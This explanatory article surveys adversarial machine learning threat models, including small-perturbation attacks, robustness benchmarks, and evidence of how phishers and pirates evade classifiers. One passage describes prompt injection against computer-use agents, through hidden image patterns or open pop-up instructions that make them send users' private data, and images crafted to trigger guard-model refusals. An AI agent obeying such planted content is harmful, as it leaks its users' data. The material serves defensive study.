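# Choosing realistic threat models for deployed machine-learning systems

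## What a threat model is and what the small-perturbation setting assumes

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against them. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date its first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a simple learned filter and still leave it readable. In much of the research since 2014, the attacker instead alters an ordinary photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice. This setting rests on several assumptions that anyone responsible for a real system has to know before applying the results.

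A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". In machine learning, a learning algorithm produces the classifier by adjusting a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model reproduces the labels on a large collection of training examples. The developers then try the model on a test set, which contains other labeled examples that were not used in training. Usually both sets come from one source, such as a random split of the same collection of photographs, so they follow the same statistical distribution. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly. It is a fair estimate of how the model will perform on new inputs as long as they come from that distribution, but an attacker has an incentive to send inputs that don't.

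Suppose an online marketplace receives 1,000,000 photographs a day from sellers, and 1,000 of them show goods that the site bans. The base rate of banned goods, meaning their share of all uploads, is one in a thousand. A filter labels each photograph "banned" or "permitted". It catches 95% of the banned goods, or 950 a day, and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 permitted photographs, or 9,990 a day. The marketplace can't predict from these figures what will happen once sellers start trying to fool the filter.

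### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can do and is likely to do, and the defender judges the system against it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls these four parts goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy.

Biggio and Roli sort attackers' goals by the kind of damage done. An integrity violation gets something past a system that otherwise works normally, an availability violation makes the system useless to its legitimate users, and a privacy violation extracts private information about the system's users or data. In the invented marketplace, a seller of banned goods is attempting an integrity violation. A competitor who tried to get honest sellers' listings flagged would be attacking availability.

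An attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features the model computes from an input, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all of these, and one with limited knowledge knows some. Biggio and Roli point out that "zero knowledge" is a slight exaggeration, because even an outsider knows what the classifier is for and can guess what kind of data it was trained on.

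An attacker's capabilities are the parts of the system they can influence. Someone who can tamper with the training data can poison the model before anyone uses it. The sellers in the invented marketplace can only choose what to upload to a finished model, which researchers call evasion. The action space is the set of inputs an attacker is able and willing to submit. The strategy is the procedure that produces a specific input. An attacker with the model's parameters can compute its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input raise the model's error fastest, and change the input in that direction, while one with only a phone can photograph the goods again from another angle.

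These four parts usually describe only how the attacker relates to the model, but Apruzzese and colleagues stress that a deployed system has other components around the model.

Writing down a threat model is useful even when security isn't the motive. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe that without one, a claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Some attacker can always win, for instance by flipping bits in the stored parameters. A claim such as "our filter is robust" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which attackers the filter is robust against.

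Researchers also distinguish attacks by the error that counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. If the attacker wants a cat classified as "dog", for example, "truck" is a failure. Older security papers use "targeted" for an attack on a particular user or service, so Biggio and Roli avoid confusion by calling the error specific in a targeted attack and generic in an untargeted one. With only two labels the distinction disappears, because a banned photograph can only be mislabeled as "permitted". The direction of the error still matters, because a seller in the invented marketplace gains when "banned" turns into "permitted" and gains nothing from the reverse.

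Defenders also differ in when they act. A reactive defender waits for an attack, studies it and patches the system. A proactive defender simulates likely attacks and fixes the weaknesses they expose before the system goes into use. Biggio and Roli describe the history of spam filtering as mostly reactive. Spammers misspelled the words that filters looked for and padded their messages with innocent ones. In 2005 they moved the text into attached images. Defenders responded by fingerprinting known spam images and running text recognition on suspect ones. Spammers then covered the images with noise much like that of a CAPTCHA, and defenders trained classifiers on low-level visual features.

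Reacting to attacks after they appear has one advantage, as *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains. If an attack procedure does not depend on the defender's current model, it produces inputs with a stable statistical pattern, and the defender can collect those inputs and train on them. A proactive defender has no such samples and must withstand attacks that nobody has yet tried.

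### Two meanings of "adversarial example"

Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The input need not resemble any other input, so a spam image composed from scratch qualifies, as would a photograph in the invented marketplace that shows a banned knife half wrapped in a towel. Many papers use the term more narrowly, for an input made by slightly changing one that the model had handled correctly.

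The narrow meaning goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), presented at a conference in 2014. They took an image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The exact search is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method. They found such changes for every network and image they tried. In one set of photographs, changes that are hard to see made the network label every image "ostrich".

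Random noise was far less effective than designed changes. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits barely readable still left 51% correctly classified. Designed changes roughly one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Szegedy and colleagues were interested in the scientific question of why a network that generalises well to new photographs should fail on images almost identical to familiar ones.

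A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made the small change part of the definition of an adversarial example. Security became a common motive for the work that followed, and by 2018 Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, could infer one set of standard rules behind well over fifty papers, many of which never stated them. The narrow definition is still in use, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). For a deployed system, the broad definition is the safer choice, because a seller whose photograph gets through doesn't care how it relates to an earlier one. We call the narrow case the small-perturbation setting.

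### The setting in symbols

The rules run as follows. Chance picks an image x, with correct label y, from the data, and the attacker receives it. The attacker may add a change d, provided that the size of d, measured by a norm and written ‖d‖, does not exceed a limit ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker's task is to

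> maximise L(x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Call the change that the attacker settles on d′, and write f(x) for the label that the model gives to x. The evaluator then computes

> robust error = average over all (x, y) of 1[f(x + d′) ≠ y],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Robust accuracy is one minus this error. Clean accuracy is the share of correct labels when d is zero throughout.

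Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a training method out of nearly the same expression. They look for the parameters θ that solve

> minimise over θ: average over all (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + d, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the search for a model that withstands it. In practice, the developer generates new attacks on the training images at each step and trains on the altered images, which is called adversarial training. If the worst-case loss were close to zero on every image, no change within the budget could fool the model.

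Goodfellow and colleagues approximate the inner maximum in a single step, shifting every input number by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Mądry and colleagues take many smaller steps and bring the image back within the budget after each one. Such small shifts suffice because their effects add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker shifts each number by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, the sum increases by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. Images contain thousands of numbers, so the total change can be large even when ε is tiny.

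### Measuring the size of a change

Three norms are common, and three possible changes to a small image can illustrate them. The image has three grey pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

| Change to the three pixels | l∞: largest single change | l2: square root of the summed squares | l0: number of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+3, −4, 0) | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| (+8, +8, +8) | 8 | 13.9 | 3 |
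| (0, 0, +40) | 40 | 40 | 1 |

The norm determines which changes the attacker may make. An l∞ budget of 8 allows the first two changes but not the third. An l0 budget of one pixel allows only the third, and an l2 budget of 10 allows only (+3, −4, 0).

Researchers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so an l∞ budget of 8 steps becomes 8/255, about 3% of the range. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and the attacker may move each of them by up to 8/255 in either direction. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of photographs, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each contains 3,072 numbers. In the simple additive model above, shifting all of them by 8/255 moves the sum about as far as switching 96 numbers of average weight from one end of the range to the other.

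Goodfellow and colleagues originally justified the l∞ limit by noting that an ordinary digital image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, so no sensible classifier should respond to one. The usual budget is now 8/255, which is too large for that argument, so its justification has to be that people still see the same picture.

A common l2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is tighter because, spread evenly over all 3,072 numbers, it permits a shift of only about 2.3 steps in each. An l0 budget limits how many pixels can change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) lets the attacker change 20 pixels against adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, and up to 100 on the larger ImageNet photographs.

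### What the best scores mean

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It ranks models by their lowest known robust accuracy, which is the AutoAttack figure unless another attack has produced a lower one. In April 2026 the top entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. An ordinary model with no defence gets 94.78% clean and 0% under attack, and the entry from Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the same model first in June, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 defended models in this category in July, none of them newer than 2024.

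Two higher robust accuracies have been reported. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which Bunzel gives as the best result, but a stronger attack has since cut its leaderboard figure to 73.10%. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% for a model with built-in randomness, using a different version of AutoAttack. Accuracy fell to 70.59% under a transfer attack, in which they built the altered images against a substitute model and then used them on the real one. Both drops show that a reported robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. Nobody can compute the true worst change exactly, so the real figure may be lower.

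The score assumes the most damaging change the evaluator can find for each image, but it averages over randomly chosen starting images, so it is a worst case only with respect to the change. At 73.71%, AutoAttack failed on about 74 of every 100 test images. An attacker who can choose the starting image will choose from the 26 on which it succeeded, which include about 6 that the model got wrong even unaltered.

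Robust accuracy of 100% is not a sensible target at this budget either. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that it will level off near 90% even with larger models and more data. In a small study, they found that people also score about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer fit their original label. Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unattacked inputs. Bunzel reports that this accuracy averages 87.49% across the 98 defended models, compared with 99.50% for the best undefended one.

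Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats imperfectly. They defend the limits as a well-defined exercise, arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

The staff of the invented marketplace would first ask whether its sellers resemble the attacker in these rules. Next they would find out who actually attacks and how, and where the filter fits among the site's other checks. They would then write down what a seller can change in a photograph, what the seller knows and how many attempts the site allows, and compare the seller's costs with their own. After that, they would choose test photographs that match real uploads, run the tests, and revise the threat model whenever sellers change their methods.

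## Whether the small-perturbation setting fits a given system

A seller who wants to list a banned knife on the hypothetical marketplace has no reason to keep the photograph close to an earlier one. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues used observations like this to argue that the attacker in the standard small-perturbation setting did not resemble anyone who attacks real products. They did not object to studying the setting for other reasons, but they argued that anyone who studies a threat model for security reasons should be able to name at least one real system it fits.

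### Five action spaces

Attackers can be sorted by action space, which depends on whether they must start from a given input and what conditions their final input must meet.

| Action space | Starting input | Condition on the final input | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Given | A person cannot tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Given | It still shows the same particular thing | Pirate stream of a boxing match |
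| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It looks genuine to a person | Disguise worn past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a certain message or function | Spam |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past an automated copyright check. The stream must still show the match, but viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Pirates have re-filmed television screens and hidden whole films inside 360-degree videos.

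In the disguise example, a site has banned a group of people. Cameras search for their faces, and guards who don't know them watch for odd behaviour. Any member may try any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Without the guards, the disguise wouldn't have to meet even that condition. A spammer can create an image from scratch as long as it delivers the advertisement, and a thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

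Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product, service or system in which attackers are limited to indistinguishable changes, and found none. Attackers often benefit from subtlety because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may run longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't find an undetectable change can still make a visible one, or start from a different input. Since subtlety is only a preference, a defence that assumes attackers are limited to subtle changes stops only those who keep to them.

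### Subtle changes and easier routes

Some defence papers mentioned real threats. Gilmer and colleagues went through these threats and asked whether a motivated attacker would bother with a small change.

The most common example was an attacker who alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it and crashes. This attacker doesn't need to be subtle. A well-known physical demonstration used changes that anyone could see, and even those took far more skill than hanging a bag over the sign, covering it with a picture of another sign or knocking it down. Knocking the sign down works from every angle, in any light and against any model. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them, so a car's designers have to handle missing and misleading signs anyway. Carlini and colleagues add that few real attackers would have a financial motive to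 harm self-driving cars.

At least two papers proposed protecting malware detectors against an attacker who changes a few of the features the detector computes from a malicious program. A malware author has no reason to start from a randomly chosen malicious program or to limit how many features change. The program has to run and do its damage, but its author can change the code in a vast number of ways without preventing this. Sophisticated malware authors already encrypt the harmful part and randomise the code that decrypts it.

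In face recognition, the proposed attack was a pair of glasses that made the software mistake the wearer for someone with permission to enter. If a guard compares the visitor with the photograph the software matched, the glasses fail, and the attacker would do better with a prosthetic mask good enough to fool both the guard and the software. Without that check, the visitor only needs to avoid looking suspicious.

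Number plates come closer to fitting the small-perturbation setting, because a driver whom the police might stop has a reason to keep the plate looking normal. But a person may review the photograph when a traffic camera misreads a plate, so the driver gains little from fooling only the software. Gilmer and colleagues expected drivers to prefer methods that also defeat human reviewers, such as a spray that overexposes the photograph, a retractable cover or fake mud.

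Drivers' later efforts against Flock, a company whose cameras log the plates of passing cars across the United States, mostly follow that prediction. Jalopnik's *YouTuber Invents Device That Hides License Plates From Flock Cameras* describes a pane of glass over the plate that turns opaque near known camera positions and clears afterwards. It also mentions mechanical plate flippers, which some states are trying to eliminate. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) reports that Bill Swearingen demonstrated a Toyota wrapped in a computer-generated pattern at a security conference in August 2026. That attack uses machine learning, but the change to the car is obvious. It is also uncertain how widely the attack works. According to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, the project's published scores come from simulated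 printing and filming with full access to the models. The best pattern against a detector taken from a real camera evaded it in 148 of 240 trials, and no single pattern beat all eleven targets.

The Blaze's *This new tech defeats license plate cameras 'ethically and legally'* (2026) describes a patterned frame that leaves the plate readable to people, though its designer has not tried it on a real Flock camera. The frame is in plain view and only the plate has to stay legible, so this is a content-preserving change.

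### Why norms measure perception badly

Even an attacker who did have to go unnoticed would not be limited to changes that are small in norm. Suppose the left half of a 32-by-32 image is black and the right half is white. If the picture is shifted one pixel to the right, a person will hardly notice, but 32 pixels along the boundary change from white to black, the largest change possible. The l∞ distance is 255 steps, against a usual budget of 8. With three colour values per pixel, each scaled from 0 to 1, the l2 distance is about 9.8, against a usual budget of 0.5. The small-perturbation setting rules out this shift but allows faint noise over the whole image, which may be easier to see.

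*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares attacks with harmless edits using LPIPS, which estimates perceived difference with a neural network. Attacks at 8/255 averaged 0.067, while a two-pixel crop, resized to fit, scored 0.074 and re-saving the image as a near-lossless JPEG scored 0.006. On a minority of images, the attack was visible on close inspection.

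Two images separated by a small distance can also differ greatly in meaning. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of deleting a few important edges, which changes few pixels but can change what a person sees. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, 727 of the 2,629 images that had fooled the model apparently no longer showed the original object clearly.

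Researchers rarely chose norms because of evidence about perception. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveys 32 papers, of which 27 used pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human vision, and the rest gave no reason. The paper's experiments on what people notice count against pixel norms and also against the obvious replacements, including measures based on neural networks such as LPIPS. What people notice also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look closely.

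In an online commentary, a reader of Gilmer and colleagues made the fair objection that researchers can't say exactly which changes preserve an image's content unless they know which images people treat as equivalent for the task. Working that out may be as hard as building a perfect classifier, which helps explain why researchers still use norms, since anyone can compute them. The difficulty is smaller for the staff of a single product. Staff at the invented marketplace, for example, don't need a general theory of content, because they can ask people whether they can tell what is for sale in a photograph.

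### A strong defence under different rules

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues tried one such alternative rule on a defence by Mądry and colleagues for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The defence was the best available for MNIST in the small-perturbation setting. It was built to withstand l∞ changes of up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and many researchers had failed to break it within that limit.

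In one study, researchers imagined a classifier that has to block embarrassing photographs of a particular person. The attacker may change anything as long as the person remains recognisable. To apply the same rule to images of digits, they altered only the background, counting every pixel within two steps of a bright one as part of the digit. The model's robust accuracy fell to 0%. In a second test, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, trying a new line each time until the model made a mistake. This attack required no knowledge of the model and took a median of 6 queries.

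Neither test refuted the defence's own claim. The background changes were so large that a norm budget of that size would have let an attacker turn one digit into another. Carlini and colleagues later wrote that an attack outside the stated threat model can show that a system is of limited use, but does not break the defence. The tests did weaken the hope of Goodfellow and colleagues, who had meant the norm limit as an easy exercise whose solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best defences trained models directly against norm-limited changes, and the protection did not seem to carry over. The digits are a toy case, though, so the two figures can't be applied to a current photograph filter.

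### The test set attack

An attacker can also leave the input alone. In a test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. If the model errs on a share e of such inputs and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

> 1 − (1 − e)^k.

The hypothetical filter misses 5% of banned goods, so a seller with ten photographs has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. If the marketplace switches to a filter that resists small changes better but misses 8%, the chance rises to 57%. These figures treat each photograph as an independent attempt. Ten photographs of one knife on one tablecloth are not independent, so the real chances would be lower. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed also raised the error rate on unaltered inputs, which made them easier to beat for any attacker willing to use such an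 input.

If the new filter's extra errors were all permitted photographs wrongly flagged, honest sellers would suffer, but banned goods would be no easier to list. The marketplace therefore has to compare the share of banned goods that each filter misses. Overall clean accuracy combines both kinds of error, and when only one item in a thousand is banned, it depends almost entirely on results for permitted goods.

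Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that an attacker may need only one successful input, because they can send the same one every time. People without any expertise can find such inputs. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled a phone app whose only function was to recognise hot dogs, and found that users had succeeded with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

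Goodfellow co-authored the 2018 critique but disagreed with part of it. His co-authors held that a model that errs on more of the possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow thought the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat one. Later work narrowed the apparent disagreement. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) presents evidence that errors on randomly corrupted images and errors under small designed changes have the same underlying cause. If so, a defence that really makes a model more robust to designed changes should also reduce its errors on noisy images, which is easy to test.

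### Reasons to study small changes anyway

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for testing a model's worst case, only one of which is to stop an attacker. Another is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion times, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search might find it quickly. The third is to measure how far machines fall short of people, who cope far better with the changes that ruin a model's accuracy.

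Searching for rare failures makes sense even if nobody ever attacks the system. A carmaker might look for small changes that mislead its sign reader because dirt or glare could produce something similar. If a determined search finds no failures, accidents probably won't cause any either. But a failure that the search does find may be one that would almost never happen by chance, since random noise does far less damage than designed changes of the same size.

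In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a paper mainly about language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) agree with Carlini and colleagues that robustness to small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. It is necessary against an attacker who can submit any image file and knows how to find the damaging change, because this attacker can exploit a model that fails on small changes. The claim is weaker for an attacker who can't compute such a change, or whose change has to survive a printer, a camera or a resizing step. It also leaves open how much a defender should give up for this robustness. A marketplace becomes less secure if it misses more knives in order to resist changes that no seller makes.

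Goodfellow defends the setting as basic research and almost entirely gives up the claim to practical security. In the lecture, he calls norm limits a "toy game" and the fruit fly of the field, useful because the problem is clear and hard. The limits are meant to supply labels cheaply. To score a model on an altered image, the evaluator has to know the right answer, and paying people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the evaluator can reuse the original image's label. The limit should therefore be as large as possible without changing the correct label, whether or not a person can see the change.

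This answers much of the criticism about perception, but not the 727 images from Bartoldson and colleagues, because the reused labels no longer seemed to hold for those. It also offers little to someone with a product to protect. Goodfellow accepts this in the lecture and calls for a practical benchmark based on more realistic scenarios. Rando and colleagues also accept both real vulnerabilities and scientific understanding as reasons for research, provided that a paper is explicit about which it serves. They add that this problem is still open after a decade, and that if researchers can't solve one this precise, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

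Security engineers may distrust discussions of realistic attackers because they usually assume a strong one. Carlini and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the system works and keep secret only something easy to replace, such as a key. Gilmer and colleagues accept that designers should rely on few secrets, but warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make a threat model too pessimistic.

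A cautious defender would assume an attacker with at least as much freedom as real attackers have, both in what they know and in what they can submit. The small-perturbation setting only partly meets this standard. It usually gives the attacker perfect knowledge, which a spammer or a driver with a muddy plate doesn't have, but it forbids large changes and a free choice of starting image, though both are easy for such people.

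### Systems in which attackers must stay close to an original

The small-perturbation setting fits several systems better than it fits stop signs. In copyright matching, the starting point is fixed, because the pirate wants to upload a particular song. In *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) rebuilt a published method of song recognition as a small neural network. They computed changes to 30-second clips of two hit songs against this network, then used the altered clips in a transfer attack on two commercial services. With large enough changes, they fooled both the AudioTag recognition service and YouTube's Content ID. One version of the attack produced a result that sounded more like a remix. The researchers kept their changes within an l∞ budget for convenience, but the pirate needs a content-preserving change, which can exceed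 that budget as long as listeners still recognise the song.

The same goes for removing watermarks, which are hidden signals that mark where an image came from. In a 2024 contest, described in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), the organisers scored entrants on how many watermarks a detector still found and on image quality, judged by a blend of eight measures. The attack in *ProxyEraseAgent* (2026) can bend, compress or reconstruct the picture, as well as make gradient-based changes. Slight bending can exceed any usual norm budget and still leave a good picture.

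With protective cloaks, the defender makes the small perturbations and the attacker responds to them. Artists use *Glaze* (2023) to add faint changes to their pictures before posting them, so that an image generator trained on the pictures learns the wrong style. The artist has to stay close to the original because the picture is the product, but the mimic is under no such limit. In the experiments of *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), people compared imitations made from protected and unprotected art. When the mimic first added noise to the protected pictures and upscaled them, the median success rate across artists was 40%, where 50% would mean that the protection had made no difference. By choosing the best of four methods, the mimic matched the unprotected results for most artists.

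Some attack images have to fool an AI agent without making a person suspicious. *MIP against Agent* (2025) concerns agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. The attacker hides a computed pattern in a desktop wallpaper or a social media picture, and an agent that captures it sends the user's private data to the attacker. The user sees the picture too, so it has to look harmless, but the attacker chooses it and the user has no original to compare it with. This makes it a non-suspicious input. Often the attack doesn't even have to look harmless. The attacks in *VPI-Bench* (2025) are instructions written openly in pop-ups, messages and emails, and they work because agents handle these with nobody watching.

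*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attack on the availability of an AI system through its guard model, which screens requests for unsafe content. The attacker takes harmless pictures, applies an l∞-bounded change that makes the guard model flag them, and posts them online. Anyone who then uses one in a request gets a refusal. The attack depends on people using the pictures without knowing they were altered. These people have no original for comparison, so the picture only has to look normal.

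The standard setting fits ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance better. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) replied directly to the 2018 critique within months in *AdVersarial*, calling the setting "entirely appropriate" for these blockers. An ad network has to show the advertisement its client supplied, so it can't try others until one gets past the blocker, and it wants the page to look the same to the reader. The blocker runs in the reader's browser, so the network can download the classifier and study it, which makes perfect knowledge a realistic assumption.

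Tramèr and colleagues evaded all seven visual classifiers they tested. Changes of at most 2/255 always succeeded against two of the neural networks. On one news site, a single reusable pattern for the advertisements, at 4/255, hid them from a full-page detector 95% of the time. One classifier shrinks each image and records which pixels are brighter than average. It ignores small norm changes by design, so it would have appeared secure in a norm-based test. But adding up to three empty rows or columns of pixels, which readers would not notice either, defeated it every time.

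There were also easier ways to evade ad blockers. Facebook was already scrambling the page code behind its "Sponsored" label, which works against any blocker that relies on that code and is invisible to readers. A small visual change is the natural attack only against a blocker that judges the page purely by how it looks. Even then, a faint texture in an advertisement probably wouldn't bother readers or advertisers much, so the change needs to be unobtrusive rather than undetectable.

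The case for the small-perturbation setting is strongest for printed ballots. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who controls a ballot printer and wants candidate A to beat candidate B. The attacker adds faint noise to the empty bubble beside A's name so that the vote-counting model classifies it as filled. A voter who leaves the race blank is then counted as voting for A. A voter who fills in B's bubble appears to have chosen both candidates, and in the case they analyse, officials discard that vote.

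Let p be B's true share of the ballots and Δ B's lead over A. Each altered ballot reduces B's margin by 1 + Δ − p votes on average, so the share of ballots that the attacker must alter to erase the lead is about

> Δ / (1 + Δ − p).

If B has 49% and leads by one percentage point, the share of ballots altered is 0.01 / 0.52, or 1.9%, assuming that the model misreads every altered bubble. With 100,000 ballots, about 1,900 voters would see an altered ballot, and any of them could report a visible mark. The ballot's layout is fixed, so the attacker can't start from a different one. It is also fair to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge, because US standards for voting equipment forbid manufacturers to keep their specifications proprietary.

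This is a plausible example of an indistinguishable change, something the setting lacked in 2018, though it depends on officials adopting such models. Kamal and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves, none of which were in use in US elections. The choice of norm also mattered. Attacks using l2 and l∞ budgets worked best on screen, but when the researchers printed and scanned 144,000 altered bubbles, the most effective attacks used l2 budgets or l1 budgets, which limit the sum of all the changes.

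### Three questions for the marketplace

Three questions settle whether the setting fits a system:

1. Does the attacker have to work from an input that someone else has chosen?
2. Would the attack fail if a person noticed the change?
3. Is a small, computed change easier for the attacker than any other route to the same goal?

If all three answers are yes, as they may be for ballots, and the norm roughly matches what people notice, robust accuracy measures performance against a real threat. If any answer is no, the defender should start from a different action space.

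For a seller of banned knives on the invented marketplace, all three answers are no. The seller can take another photograph. Buyers want the sale to go through and don't mind an odd picture. A human reviewer would object to the knife, which an invisible change to the pixels doesn't hide. Trying ten ordinary photographs is easier and already gives a 40% chance of success, with no need for a substitute model or a gradient.

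The case is less clear for a competitor who wants honest listings removed. The competitor could publish doctored product photographs for other sellers to copy. Sellers would avoid any that looked wrong, so the answer to the second question is yes. But the competitor chooses the photographs, and reporting the listings as fraudulent would probably be less work.

The staff would therefore describe the main attacker as someone who may submit any photograph in which a buyer can recognise the goods. If two filters missed equally few of those photographs, the staff might still use robust accuracy to choose between them.

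## Finding out who attacks and by what means

A knife seller will plausibly simply take another photograph, but this is a guess until the staff of the invented marketplace check it. They can look in the site's logs, ask people who run similar systems, search public incident databases and read security companies' reports on particular attackers. All of these sources leave out some attacks.

### What a system's own logs show

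Apruzzese and colleagues searched the logs of a commercial product that detects phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The product runs several image classifiers on a screenshot of the page. Each does one job, such as recognising the logo, comparing the page with the genuine one or finding a form to fill in. Together they produce a score, which the product uses to block or allow the page. If the score is too uncertain, a human analyst looks at the page.

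The study covered the 40 domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and was uncertain about 9,174. Two of the researchers checked these screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after viewing 4,600. The detector was uncertain about the other 4,500 because they were unlike anything in its training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

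Apruzzese and colleagues then worked out what the phishers had done to the 100 pages.

| What the phisher did | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Duplicated forms or images | 10 |
| Put a pattern in the background | 8 |
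| Disguised the "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masked part of the image | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several methods. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name. Most of these tricks are old. Phishers, for example, have been distorting text to confuse text-recognition software for decades. The researchers concluded that the phishers had probably not computed any gradients, since simple edits worked well enough.

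MITRE, an American non-profit, lists the study in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to MITRE (2026), the altered logos got past the classifier that looks for imitated brands, but other components of the system still flagged the pages. Spammers on Facebook also have to get past several layers of defence.

The study can't show how common gradient-based attacks are. Its sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. Analysts never saw pages that the detector passed as harmless with high confidence, which is the result a skilled attacker would aim for. The sample therefore probably over-represents crude attacks that only partly worked. A screenshot also doesn't reveal how an attacker made the page, and a reviewer working by eye could easily overlook faint computed noise. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they could be certain of the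 method only by asking the attacker, though they hope that forensic methods will eventually help.

The result is stronger as evidence of what phishers do. They try to get past image classifiers, and simple edits can make a commercial one uncertain. Possible adversarial examples made up about 2% of the reviewed pages that the classifier was uncertain about, but this is weak evidence of their share of all phishing pages.

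The invented marketplace would have the same trouble with its logs. Its filter flags 10,940 photographs a day, and 950 of them show banned goods, so reviewers soon learn how unsuccessful sellers behave. The successful sellers' 50 photographs of banned goods are among the 989,060 that the filter passes. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of those at random would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one of the 50.

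The staff need quicker ways to find misses, such as following up complaints from buyers or checking the other listings of accounts they have already closed. If one in a hundred of the photographs the filter passed from closed accounts shows banned goods, checking 1,000 of them would find about ten misses. These would come from sellers careless enough to get caught in some other way, so the staff should also keep making some random checks. At 1,000 a day, random checks would find one miss roughly every 20 days.

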